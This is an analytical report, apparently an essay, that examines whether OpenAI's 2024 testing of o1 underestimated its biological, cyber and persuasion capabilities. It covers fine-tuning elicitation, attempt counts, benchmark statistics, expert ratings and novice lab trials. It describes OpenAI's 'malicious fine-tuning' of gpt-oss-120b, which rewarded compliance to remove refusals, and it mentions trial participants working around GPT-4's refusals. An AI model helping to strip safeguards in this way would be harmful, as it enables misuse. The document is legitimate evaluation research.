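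Because the original experiments used different tasks, the review converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means the developer would have needed five times as much training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Most enhancements had a gain above 5, and some above 20. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

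OpenAI had promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. By that measure, a single enhancement that gives a fivefold gain could change a model by more than the amount OpenAI considered enough to require new tests.

These figures cannot be applied directly to o1. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's results and ran no experiments, and an enhancement that helps with arithmetic may not help with virology. OpenAI had also already built some of these enhancements into its models or tests. For example, it gave o1 hacking tools during testing and had trained it to reason step by step, so a prompt asking it to do so would have added little. The gain still available in late 2024 was therefore probably smaller than the review's headline figures, though METR's experience adapting its scaffold for o1 suggests it was not trivial.

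The number of attempts also affects whether a test shows that a model can solve a task. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 5 per cent, that chance is 46 per cent with 12 attempts and 79 per cent with 30.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each hacking challenge for o3, as it had for o1, while Anthropic reported results for 30 attempts. The institute also found that OpenAI's self-improvement tests often allowed o3 only one attempt. A hacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked, and so may keep trying until one does. Repeated attempts are less useful to a novice in a laboratory, who may not be able to tell a good protocol from a bad one and may need weeks to try each.

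Even with fine-tuning, testers may miss some of what a model can do. When researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT-3.5 to play chess, it ended up at very different levels of play depending on how the prompts presented the game. A poor result after one round of fine-tuning may therefore reflect a poor choice of prompt format. Adler's proposal would have improved OpenAI's estimates, but they still would not have been a firm upper limit.

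### OpenAI's attempt to build a dangerous model in 2025

In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI did much of what Adler had wanted it to do with o1. Anyone would be able to download and retrain the new reasoning model, so neither refusals nor monitoring could stop someone determined to misuse it. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the work and calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

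They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which removed its refusals, and then trained it for one kind of harm at a time. For biology, they let it browse the web and trained it on problems related to creating a threat, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. For cybersecurity, they had it practise hacking-competition challenges in a programming environment.

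The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other models that people could already download, but it was not a large advance over them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version of gpt-oss-120b had not reached High, and OpenAI released the model.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour on how much stronger the models could have been than the versions it tested. Experts with one of the best training systems in the world tried to make a model dangerous, and they improved it by less than it needed to match o3. If fine-tuning had improved o1 by about as much, it could easily have raised o1's scores without taking it to High. This argument is most persuasive for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had rated o1 two levels below High.

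o1 may have had more to gain from fine-tuning than gpt-oss-120b. It was one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and its testers kept running into faults in formatting and tool use that further training can often correct. OpenAI had another eight months to fix such faults before it released gpt-oss-120b, so fine-tuning probably had less ability left to uncover in that model. The study also covered only biology and cybersecurity, so it does not measure how much special training might have improved o1's ability to do AI research on its own.

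The conclusion about gpt-oss-120b also depends on OpenAI having been right that o3 was below High. Luca Righetti argued that the biology tests OpenAI had used for o1-preview could not distinguish a model that helps novices from one that does not. If that is also true of similar tests, a fine-tuned model's scoring below o3 on them would not show that it was below High.

The study shows that the test Adler asked for was practical by August 2025. It was probably practical in 2024 too, at least in a simpler form, because OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and already had a stock of hacking challenges it could use for training. Testing for biology would have been harder, because the company would have needed problems that resembled the work of making a weapon and had answers it could check.

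## Whether o1 could help a novice make a biological weapon

OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1 below High for biological threats because it judged that novices would lack the necessary laboratory skills. Its evidence in 2024 was experts' opinions and written questions about laboratory work. The first results from novices using o1 in a laboratory appeared about a year after the model's release.

### The three tests of o1-preview

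Luca Righetti checked whether each of the three multiple-choice tests OpenAI had cited for o1-preview was clearly easier than helping a novice make a biological weapon, and whether the model had clearly failed it.

ProtocolQA comes from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for biology. Each question describes a standard laboratory procedure with a mistake or gap, and the model must choose the correction. Righetti considered the test fairly easy compared with real laboratory work, partly because the model only has to recognise the right answer. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence for OpenAI's Medium rating.

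But o1-preview did well, scoring 74.5 per cent in a near-final version and 81 per cent in the final one, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-4o. FutureHouse's human experts, who could search the internet, had scored about 79 per cent, a figure OpenAI left out of its September card. With 108 questions, the margin of error on a score of 81 per cent is about 7 points either way, so the test provides no evidence that o1-preview was worse than the experts.

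OpenAI wrote the next test with Gryphon Scientific. It covers tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people in a field pick up from colleagues and their own failed experiments. The near-final o1-preview scored 69.1 per cent and GPT-4o 66.7 per cent. OpenAI called the improvement non-trivial, but Righetti thought it looked trivial.

His stronger objection was that OpenAI had given no expert score to compare with the 69 per cent. Even experts rarely get full marks on such tests, because the official answers are sometimes wrong or disputed. In one well-known set of graduate-level science questions, only 74 per cent have uncontroversially correct answers. If Gryphon's questions had similar faults, o1-preview might already have matched the experts. An average can also hide a dangerous strength, since a model that averages 66 per cent might score 90 per cent on one pathogen and 40 per cent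 on another.

The third test, Cloning Scenarios, is also from FutureHouse and was much harder for o1-preview. Its questions are about the results of experiments that copy and join pieces of DNA in several steps. Experts need special software and typically 10 to 60 minutes for each question, and they get 60 per cent right. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, and o1-preview scored 39.4 per cent.

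This was the only clear gap Righetti found between o1-preview and the experts. But FutureHouse designed the test to see whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and the cloning needed for some viruses may be easier than the test's questions. A model could therefore fail the test and still be useful to a novice.

### How precise the cloning score was

According to Righetti, there were only 41 cloning questions, so luck could have noticeably affected the score. o1-preview's score of 39.4 per cent has a standard error of √(0.394 × 0.606 / 41), or 7.6 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 24 to 54 per cent. On these figures, o1-preview was probably better than guessing and worse than the experts, but its ability could lie anywhere in a wide range between the two.

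The true interval may be slightly wider, because OpenAI may have used 33 questions rather than 41. Righetti noticed that four of the five results OpenAI reported were exactly 39.4 per cent, which he thought unlikely to happen by chance, and he wondered whether the measurement was faulty. A 33-question test may explain the scores, since 13 right answers out of 33 is 39.4 per cent and no whole number out of 41 gives that result. US AISI used the public version of the test, which has 33 questions.

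If OpenAI used the same 33 questions, only 34 different scores were possible on a single run, so ties would be less surprising. The interval would then run from about 23 to 56 per cent. The experts' 60 per cent is still just above it, but their score is also uncertain. FutureHouse thought the experts could have done better with more effort, which would widen the gap.

Righetti also suspected that a better set-up would raise the model's score. The experts had used DNA software, which o1-preview lacked. It also had to solve each problem in one go, whereas experts break these problems into smaller ones. In a pilot study published a month after OpenAI's September card, US AISI gave o1-preview some software tools and found no clear effect on its cloning score. But o1-preview apparently did no better than GPT-4o in that study and worse than some older models, including an early Claude 3.5 at about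 50 per cent. With so few questions, this could be chance, or it could mean that nobody had yet found a good way to use o1-preview for such problems.

### What OpenAI's December tests added

For o1, OpenAI used a wider range of questions and published more expert scores. The table combines the September results for o1-preview with the December results.

| Test | OpenAI's models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
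| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | o1-preview 81% | About 79% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | All below 42% | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
| BioLP-Bench | o1 33–34%, o1-preview 36% | Average 38.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | All above 57%, none above 80% | Median 57%, consensus 80% |
| Cloning Scenarios | o1-preview 39.4% | 60% |
| Virology troubleshooting | o1 59% | None given |

The open-ended version of ProtocolQA produced the result most favorable to OpenAI. OpenAI removed the answer options from the 108 questions and gave the questions to the models and to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Every model scored below the median expert, and o1 beat GPT-4o by only 8 points. This answers two of Righetti's objections, because the models could no longer choose from a list and OpenAI had collected an expert score of its own.

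But removing the multiple-choice options also made the test harder, so failing it is less informative. The median expert got 58 per cent of the questions wrong and could presumably still work in a laboratory. OpenAI had an easy version of ProtocolQA that o1-preview passed and a hard version that the models failed, but Righetti's conditions require a single test that is clearly easy enough and that the models clearly fail.

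OpenAI also gave no score for novices on this test. A model that does worse than the median expert may still do far better than a student with one biology course, and the High threshold depends on how much the model helps such a student.

BioLP-Bench, a published test in a similar format, provides weaker support, because OpenAI reported that its models only "slightly underperform" the experts. Those experts were graduate students, since more senior scientists were too expensive to hire. More experienced people might have scored higher, so the models' real shortfall may be larger than the table shows.

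The test's author was also troubled that models performed so differently on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, which are supposed to measure similar skills. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched GPT-4o on ProtocolQA (48 per cent to 53) but scored less than half as high on BioLP-Bench (7 per cent to 17). Righetti replied that o1-preview and the experts both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-Bench, which would be expected if BioLP-Bench were simply twice as hard. That explains the results for o1-preview but not the difference between Claude and GPT-4o. At least one of the tests probably measures something besides the ability to fix a laboratory procedure.

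On tacit knowledge, OpenAI supplied the expert score Righetti had asked for, and it strengthened his case. All the models, including GPT-4o, beat the median expert, but none beat the experts' consensus. The consensus is a reasonable comparison because OpenAI scored each model on its most common answer in 32 attempts. But the comparison with a single expert is more relevant to a novice, who can easily ask a model the same question 32 times and is unlikely to have a panel of biologists to consult.

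OpenAI could reply that this kind of knowledge can't be enough to make someone dangerous, since GPT-4o passed the same mark and was rated only Low for CBRN. That may well be right, but then a score on the test is weak evidence of whether a model is High, and OpenAI cannot use it to rule out a High rating.

OpenAI tested o1 on 350 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about troubleshooting virology experiments. The model scored 59 per cent, 18 points more than GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't say how virologists had done, the same fault Righetti had found in September. OpenAI also published no expert score for 50 open-ended questions taken from problems that virologists and molecular biologists had solved in their own careers, on which the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points. It did not list Cloning Scenarios, the one test with a clear gap in September, among its tests of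 o1. Righetti had also complained that most of the September scores came from an unfinished model, and the same was true in December.

OpenAI's tests of computer tasks in biology give another reason to think it missed some of its models' abilities. In one task, models tried to order synthetic DNA online. Over ten runs with browsing software, GPT-4 Turbo and o1-mini succeeded every time, while o1 never did. GPT-4 Turbo is an older model and o1-mini a smaller one, so o1's failures probably reflect a problem with the set-up, or with how o1 used it, more than a lack of knowledge. On another task, which involved the protein-structure program AlphaFold, only a fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded, in 10 per cent of runs. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate this kind of work. The AlphaFold result also suggests that fine-tuning could bring out ability that prompts and browsing software did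 not.

### How o1 did with an expert's software

US AISI tested the effect of tools on o1 itself. US AISI and UK AISI explain in their joint report that it includes only US AISI's biology results because UK AISI chose not to publish its own. US AISI used five parts of LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. For the cloning questions and 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, it gave o1 a programming environment with software for handling DNA.

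Without tools, o1 scored below the experts on every part except the questions about reading tables. With tools, it did much better on the sequence questions and came close to the experts, but its score on the cloning questions rose only slightly. When US AISI asked o1 with tools each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, it did about as well as the experts.

This supports Righetti's suspicion that a better set-up could close the gap on cloning. To see why repetition helps, suppose a model picks the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent of the time. A single attempt will probably be wrong, but over 20 attempts the right answer will usually be the most common. A novice could pick the most common answer without knowing any biology, although this would not help with questions on which the model keeps making the same mistake.

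The test had 33 questions, so a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and US AISI could not precisely measure the gap between o1 and the experts. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a model's ability. When the institute turned five types of sequence question into open-ended questions, o1 generally did worse, though many of the answers marked wrong were very close, such as a length of 380 where the official answer was 379.

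US AISI found that o1 scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, although OpenAI had found that o1-preview matched them. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Experts had been allowed to skip questions, and US AISI gave them the average mark for a random guess on each one they skipped, which raised the score o1 had to match. The two tests also used different models. It seems that small choices in how a test is run can affect whether a model is judged "expert level".

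US AISI thought better tools might raise o1's scores further. Much like Righetti, it thought multiple-choice tests are most informative when a model does far worse than experts. When the scores are close, testers need to watch people do practical work in a laboratory. US AISI had no results from laboratory studies of this kind for o1, and said it was uncertain how the model's abilities would translate into real-world risk.

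*LABBench2* (2026), which describes a successor to LAB-Bench, reports that later models have passed the human score on Cloning Scenarios, and it repeats the original warning about how that score was obtained. In the new version, models must design a whole cloning procedure, which software then checks. The old test could separate o1-preview from experts in 2024, but it would no longer give a developer a reason to call a new model safe.

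### Virology questions and the doubts about o3

In 2025 SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities, and that the experts averaged 22 per cent. Many people took such results as a sign that AI could now supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks.

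The experts' 22 per cent and the 59 per cent that o1 scored on SecureBio's questions in December 2024 come from different test formats, so they can't show that o1 was better than virologists. OpenAI had the model choose one answer. In the published test, people and models have to identify every true statement in a list. With five statements, a random guesser would pick the right single answer one time in five but would get all five judgements right only one time in 32. The experts' score does show that SecureBio's questions can be very hard for experts, so a score of 59 per cent with no expert score to compare it with is poor evidence of failure.

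The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A high score is therefore limited evidence of that ability, for both o1 and o3.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated a 35 per cent chance that o3 would in retrospect seem to have met OpenAI's High threshold for CBRN, and a 25 per cent chance for gpt-oss-120b. He was fairly happy with how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b but did not think the test results ruled out a High rating.

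Greenblatt's figures are rough personal estimates, and he gave none for o1. Because o3 was stronger than o1, the same reasoning would give o1 a lower chance. He made his estimates before the laboratory results described below were available. One reader with laboratory experience replied that tests of this kind miss many necessary skills, such as pipetting without contaminating the sample. That reply supports OpenAI's reason for rating o1 below High.

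### Whether novices get more out of a model

Righetti argued that a novice and a model may do better together than the model does alone, and cited OpenAI's uplift trial with GPT-4o as evidence. Novices in the trial scored 20 to 30 per cent with only the internet and 50 to 70 per cent with GPT-4o. In the September card, GPT-4o alone appeared to score about zero. If the questions and marking were the same, the novices got far more from the model than a test of the model alone would have suggested. But Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two cards.

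Zhang and colleagues studied the same question with newer models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training worked on longer tasks that needed programming. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 per cent without the models and 28 per cent with them, slightly better than experts who had only the internet. Across all the tests, the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

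But the models usually did better alone. On LAB-Bench, for example, they scored 60 per cent by themselves and 42 per cent when novices used them. Novices often failed to get the best available answer or to recognise it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices improved on the models' scores, so Righetti's concern is justified for some kinds of problem. For most of the biology questions, a test of the model alone would have overstated what a novice could do with it.

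The models made no clear difference on a virology design task, where participants with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it scored 58 per cent. All of them had received the most important research paper in advance, and the researchers suspected that this meant the task tested reading rather than searching. Some of the models' value to novices may therefore come from finding the right information, which is easier to get elsewhere than practical skill.

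These results make it plausible that o1 also helped novices answer difficult biology questions, though probably less than the newer models did. The study took place entirely on computers, so it couldn't test OpenAI's claim that a lack of laboratory skill would stop a novice anyway.

### The first laboratory trial of o1

OpenAI announced a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory before it rated any of the three models in detail. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported on 10 July that OpenAI planned to measure how much GPT-4o helped both experts and novices with standard, safe laboratory work. The final version of the study used o1 instead, and results came out only in 2025.

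*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of the laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. They had to alter harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

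After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test confirmed the product for three people in the o1 group and two in the other.

Chance could easily explain the o1 group's better results on the first attempts. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, dividing the ten participants at random would still put at least three of those four in the o1 group 26 per cent of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the number who finished is a poor measure of what people could do alone.

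The researchers encouraged the o1 group to use "deep research", a mode for long web searches that OpenAI did not yet offer when it released o1, so any benefit may have come partly from better searching. Some participants found o1's answers so long and detailed that reading them slowed them down.

Los Alamos National Laboratory said in its summary of the study that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues more cautiously called the results consistent with such an improvement and noted that the study was too small to establish one. The study gives no strong reason to rate o1 High. But it also gives little support to OpenAI's Medium rating, because most of the internet group eventually finished, and a task that novices can complete without a model is a poor test of whether the model helps.

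### The 2026 trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants are a good match for the novices in OpenAI's definition of High.

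The participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, using only safe materials, on five tasks that together represented the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and equipment but no instructions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

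The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with AI. Given the actual rate in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

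Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have slightly reduced the chance of success, but a modest increase is more likely, and an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. People with models also got further through the procedures, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

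Active Site said in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its account of the trial, that the main result gave it some confidence that there was no large effect. That conclusion seems fair if it is limited to novices with a few hours of training in how to use AI.

### Whether hands-on skill was really the barrier

The trial supports OpenAI's conclusion that models could not turn novices into capable laboratory workers, but it supports the company's reasoning less well. Growing cells depends heavily on skills that people normally learn by watching others, such as keeping a sample sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. AI models also seemed to help most with this task, on which 69 per cent of the people using them succeeded. The difference between the groups just missed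 statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

Assembling DNA was one of the main steps at which people failed, partly because the models often gave them the wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This matters for later ratings because a better model may well stop giving wrong sequences. A company that believes physical skill is the barrier can expect that barrier to remain however much its models improve.

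Practical skill still mattered, so a novice needs more than a model that scores well on written tests. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and participants in the AI group became less convinced over time that the models were helping.

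Nobody in the trial used o1, but the OpenAI models in it included o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, which are both newer and stronger. If those models gave novices only modest help, o1 would probably not have given them much more. This is the best available evidence that OpenAI was right not to rate o1 High, even though it concerns other models and comes from a study that one of the rating's critics helped lead.

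A determined attacker could get more out of a model than these participants did. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst case, because people with more practice at using AI, or with software built around the models, might do better. An attacker could also spend more than eight weeks on the work. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. o1 would have qualified as High in 2024 only if a novice could have got far more help from it than most of these participants got from its successors.

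## How expert judgement of uplift was gathered and used

The laboratory trials came too late to inform any of the 2024 ratings. OpenAI judged how much its models helped people by having participants answer questions with and without a model, and by having experts compare the models' answers with human ones or question the models directly. These methods still required someone to decide how much help was too much.

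### A threshold without a number

OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" to define both Medium and High risk for CBRN. It gives an example figure for cybersecurity but does not specify how much improvement is meaningful for CBRN. If 45 per cent of people in a trial wrote a workable plan with a model, compared with 30 per cent without it, one expert could call the help meaningful and another could call it minor, and both would be following the framework.

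OpenAI included a mock scorecard in the framework to show what its evidence might look like. In its example of a Low CBRN rating, professional biologists and undergraduates write instructions for developing a biological agent, and neither group does better with a GPT model and a search engine than with a search engine alone. Another entry caps the increase in participants who find DNA suppliers that do not screen orders, but gives the cap only as "<X%".

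OpenAI labelled these details illustrative, and missing numbers were to be expected in December 2023. A year later, it still had not published them. In the o1 card, OpenAI gave no cut-off for any of its ten chemical and biological evaluations. It reported that o1 met the threshold for Medium, but not which result had put it there or which result would have put it at High.

When the framework came out, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* that it was "very vague" and needed more detail in several places. He also warned that it relied on the company honouring its spirit.

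### How the choice of cut-off decided the GPT-4 result

OpenAI had run into the same difficulty with an older model, GPT-4. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which it published in January 2024, describes a trial of that model with 100 people. Steven Adler, who later criticised the company's testing, co-wrote the paper.

Half the participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI gave everyone internet access and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours to answer five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. An expert from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the scores.

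With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that neither difference was statistically significant. The students' figure may be too low because they used the ordinary version of GPT-4 and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals, while the experts had a research version that didn't refuse. An underestimate for students matters because the High threshold concerns novices.

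The finding that the difference was not significant depended on a correction. If researchers run many tests, a few will probably look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5 per cent limit by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups. If it counted all 50 comparisons, a result was significant only if chance alone would produce it no more than 0.1 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

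Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the footnote described the right test. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear prediction, whereas the one obvious question in this study was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He concluded that OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

The same data therefore give different findings, depending on how one reads them:

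| Measure of accuracy | Effect of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Average score on each task, corrected for many tests | No significant increase |
| Total accuracy alone, uncorrected | Significant increase |
| People scoring at least 8 on each task | More on almost every task, but no significant increase |
| People scoring 9 or 10 on each task | Too few on four of the five tasks to tell |

OpenAI set its level of concern at a score of 8, although in principle only a 10 meant that the person could carry out the step. Marcus called the choice arbitrary and objected to any such threshold, because nobody knows how trial scores relate to real-world success. A group of attackers could take much longer than five hours and learn from failed attempts.

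Some of Marcus's own inferences go too far. He pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggested that the model could have made success four times as likely. But if the same five experts would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group 17 per cent of the time. He also noted that the GPT-4 group did better on all five tasks, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each task is an independent coin toss. But the results were not independent, because the same people did every task, and if the stronger experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all of them.

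Marcus is right on the main point, because failing to find a significant effect does not show that there is none. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects with its sample. It also wrote that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, and that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. The Bonferroni correction reduced the chance of a false alarm but raised the chance of missing a real danger, which is the opposite of what OpenAI said such a study needed.

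### The trial of GPT-4o

OpenAI ran a similar trial for GPT-4o with a better design. Novices as well as experts could now receive a research version that did not refuse, so refusals no longer had to lower the novices' scores. But OpenAI reported much less about this trial than about the earlier one. It showed the pass rates in a chart but did not state in the text how many people took part or how much improvement would have led to a Medium rating. It concluded only that GPT-4o did not advance the creation of biological threats enough "to meet our medium risk threshold".

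This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the novices' results. By Luca Righetti's figures, they did roughly twice as well with GPT-4o as with the internet alone. A model rated Low is supposed to be no more useful than a search engine, and the undergraduates in OpenAI's mock scorecard gained nothing from the model.

OpenAI could correctly reply that Medium concerns help for experts and that writing a correct answer is far from making a weapon. But a model that greatly improves novices' written plans without enabling them to make a weapon is too useful for Low and does not clearly fit the definition of Medium or High. OpenAI did not explain how it decided such cases.

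### Experts' opinions of o1's answers

For o1, OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare the model's answers to long questions about biological threats with answers written by other experts. The human answers were a demanding standard, because OpenAI took them from the three best that experts using the internet had written in the GPT-4o evaluations. It also adjusted their formatting to reduce the effect of style. The evaluators judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory.

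The version of o1 without safety training won 75 per cent of the comparisons for accuracy, 69 per cent for understanding and 80 per cent for ease of execution. These high win rates support OpenAI's view that o1 could help experts, but they are less useful for deciding whether its risk was High. A win rate measures how often one answer is better than another, but both answers can be good enough to use, or both can contain an error that would ruin the experiment. The evaluators also judged ease of execution without trying the procedures.

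OpenAI described GPT-4o as "competitive" with the same human answers and had rated it Low for biology, so the cut-off for Medium may have been between GPT-4o's results and o1's. There is no similar evidence of where the cut-off for High was. If a lack of laboratory skill would stop novices anyway, as OpenAI believed, perhaps no win rate would have led to a High rating. In that case, the comparison could support a Medium rating but could not show that o1 was below High.

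In a second study, six biology experts used o1 over a week to answer similar questions. OpenAI said the study would show how well experts performed with and without the model, but reported only their answers to a survey afterwards. All six said o1 was significantly useful beyond the internet and had sped up their searches. Two said it had helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online. They also noticed that it sometimes made up details or got them wrong.

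The six experts' opinions are relevant evidence for a Medium rating, but people can misjudge how much a tool has helped them. In the GPT-4 trial, participants with the model scored higher for accuracy but did not rate the tasks as significantly easier. OpenAI could have checked the experts' impressions by scoring their answers against those of experts who had only the internet.

### Designing a new weapon

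A CBRN rating can also reach High if a model enables an expert to develop a novel threat. A lack of laboratory skill is a much weaker defence here, since the expert may already have that skill. OpenAI hired experts from Signature Science, a firm specialising in national security and the life sciences, to test whether the version of o1 without safety training could do this. The experts designed scenarios for creating new chemical and biological threats, worked through them with the model and rated how much it helped.

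The experts rated 22 of the 34 scenarios Medium, 12 Low, and none High or Critical. They found that o1 was good at bringing together published research on modifying threats and creating new ones, but was not significantly more helpful than other resources for designing a new and feasible threat.

This is better evidence for OpenAI than the written comparisons, because the experts were testing for the ability in the definition. But 34 scenarios can miss something uncommon. If each scenario is an independent sample and a proportion *p* of all such scenarios would truly reach High, the chance of seeing none in 34 is (1 − *p*)^34. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 8.4 per cent, so with 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only rates higher than about one in 12. If the true rate were one in 50, the experts would still have had an even chance of finding no High scenario.

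The assumption of independence is doubtful because the same firm designed all the scenarios, so the experts could have overlooked the same promising idea every time. But if they concentrated on the most dangerous ideas they knew, finding none rated High is more reassuring than the calculation suggests. The calculation also depends on every rating being correct. If the experts' standard for High was too strict, testing more scenarios would repeat the error.

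The proportion may also be the wrong measure, because a real attacker does not choose a scenario at random and needs only one that works. The result would be more convincing if OpenAI had explained how the experts chose their scenarios and what o1 would have had to do for them to rate a scenario High.

### The four conversations first rated High

OpenAI used a more formal procedure for radiological and nuclear weapons. A senior member of its national security team found nine experts with experience in industry and government. The experts received training on the framework's risk levels and had to pass a 20-question quiz about those levels. They then talked with a version of o1 without safety training and rated each conversation.

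The experts at first rated four of the 42 conversations High. OpenAI sent those four to other experts, who lowered each to Low or Medium. In the final count, 32 conversations were Low and ten were Medium.

OpenAI's procedure required a second review only of conversations that first received a High rating or above. A second review is sensible when a single rating could have serious consequences, but this one could correct only ratings that were too high, not conversations wrongly rated Low or Medium. Suppose five conversations deserved a High rating, and the first experts gave it to two of them and to two others that didn't deserve it. The second review would correct the two mistaken High ratings, but the three missed conversations would remain at Low or Medium because nobody would look at them again.

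The reviewers lowered all four ratings, which suggests that the first experts leaned towards caution and so were less likely to miss cases. But it also means trained experts disagreed by at least one level about the same conversation. OpenAI didn't explain what the first experts had found alarming or why the reviewers disagreed. A second review of some conversations rated Medium would have given a better idea of how reliable the ratings were.

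### How OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion

In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI said it had used "pre-registered thresholds" for persuasion, meaning it had recorded them before seeing the results. It tested whether articles and chatbots from GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics more than articles by professional writers did. Overall they did not, but they did in three of 12 cases, which was enough for a marginal Medium rating.

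To test the voice version of GPT-4o, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78 per cent as much as human clips did, and conversations with the model shifted them 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice version Low.

OpenAI rated the text version Medium because it followed thresholds it had set beforehand. It could have used the overall result to argue that this version was also Low. Even here, outsiders could not fully check the decision, because OpenAI did not include the thresholds in its account of the results.

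OpenAI was less clear about how it chose the persuasion rating for o1. It collected 3,000 ratings of arguments written by models and by members of a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. An argument from o1 had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of being rated above a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI said a figure above 95 per cent would be clearly superhuman, but did not say whether this was its cut-off for High. The framework defines High persuasion as matching a "country-wide change agent", and it is hard to say which score on a Reddit test corresponds to that.

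### Whether OpenAI should have published its cut-offs

OpenAI has a reasonable defence for relying on experts. Outside specialists took part in the most sensitive tests, and second reviews are normal for difficult judgements. Experts can also notice problems that a simple score would not show, such as the errors that the six biologists found in o1's answers. No accepted standard specified how much uplift was dangerous, and OpenAI had publicly asked for help in setting one. If it had invented a number, critics could have called it arbitrary, as Marcus did with the score of 8.

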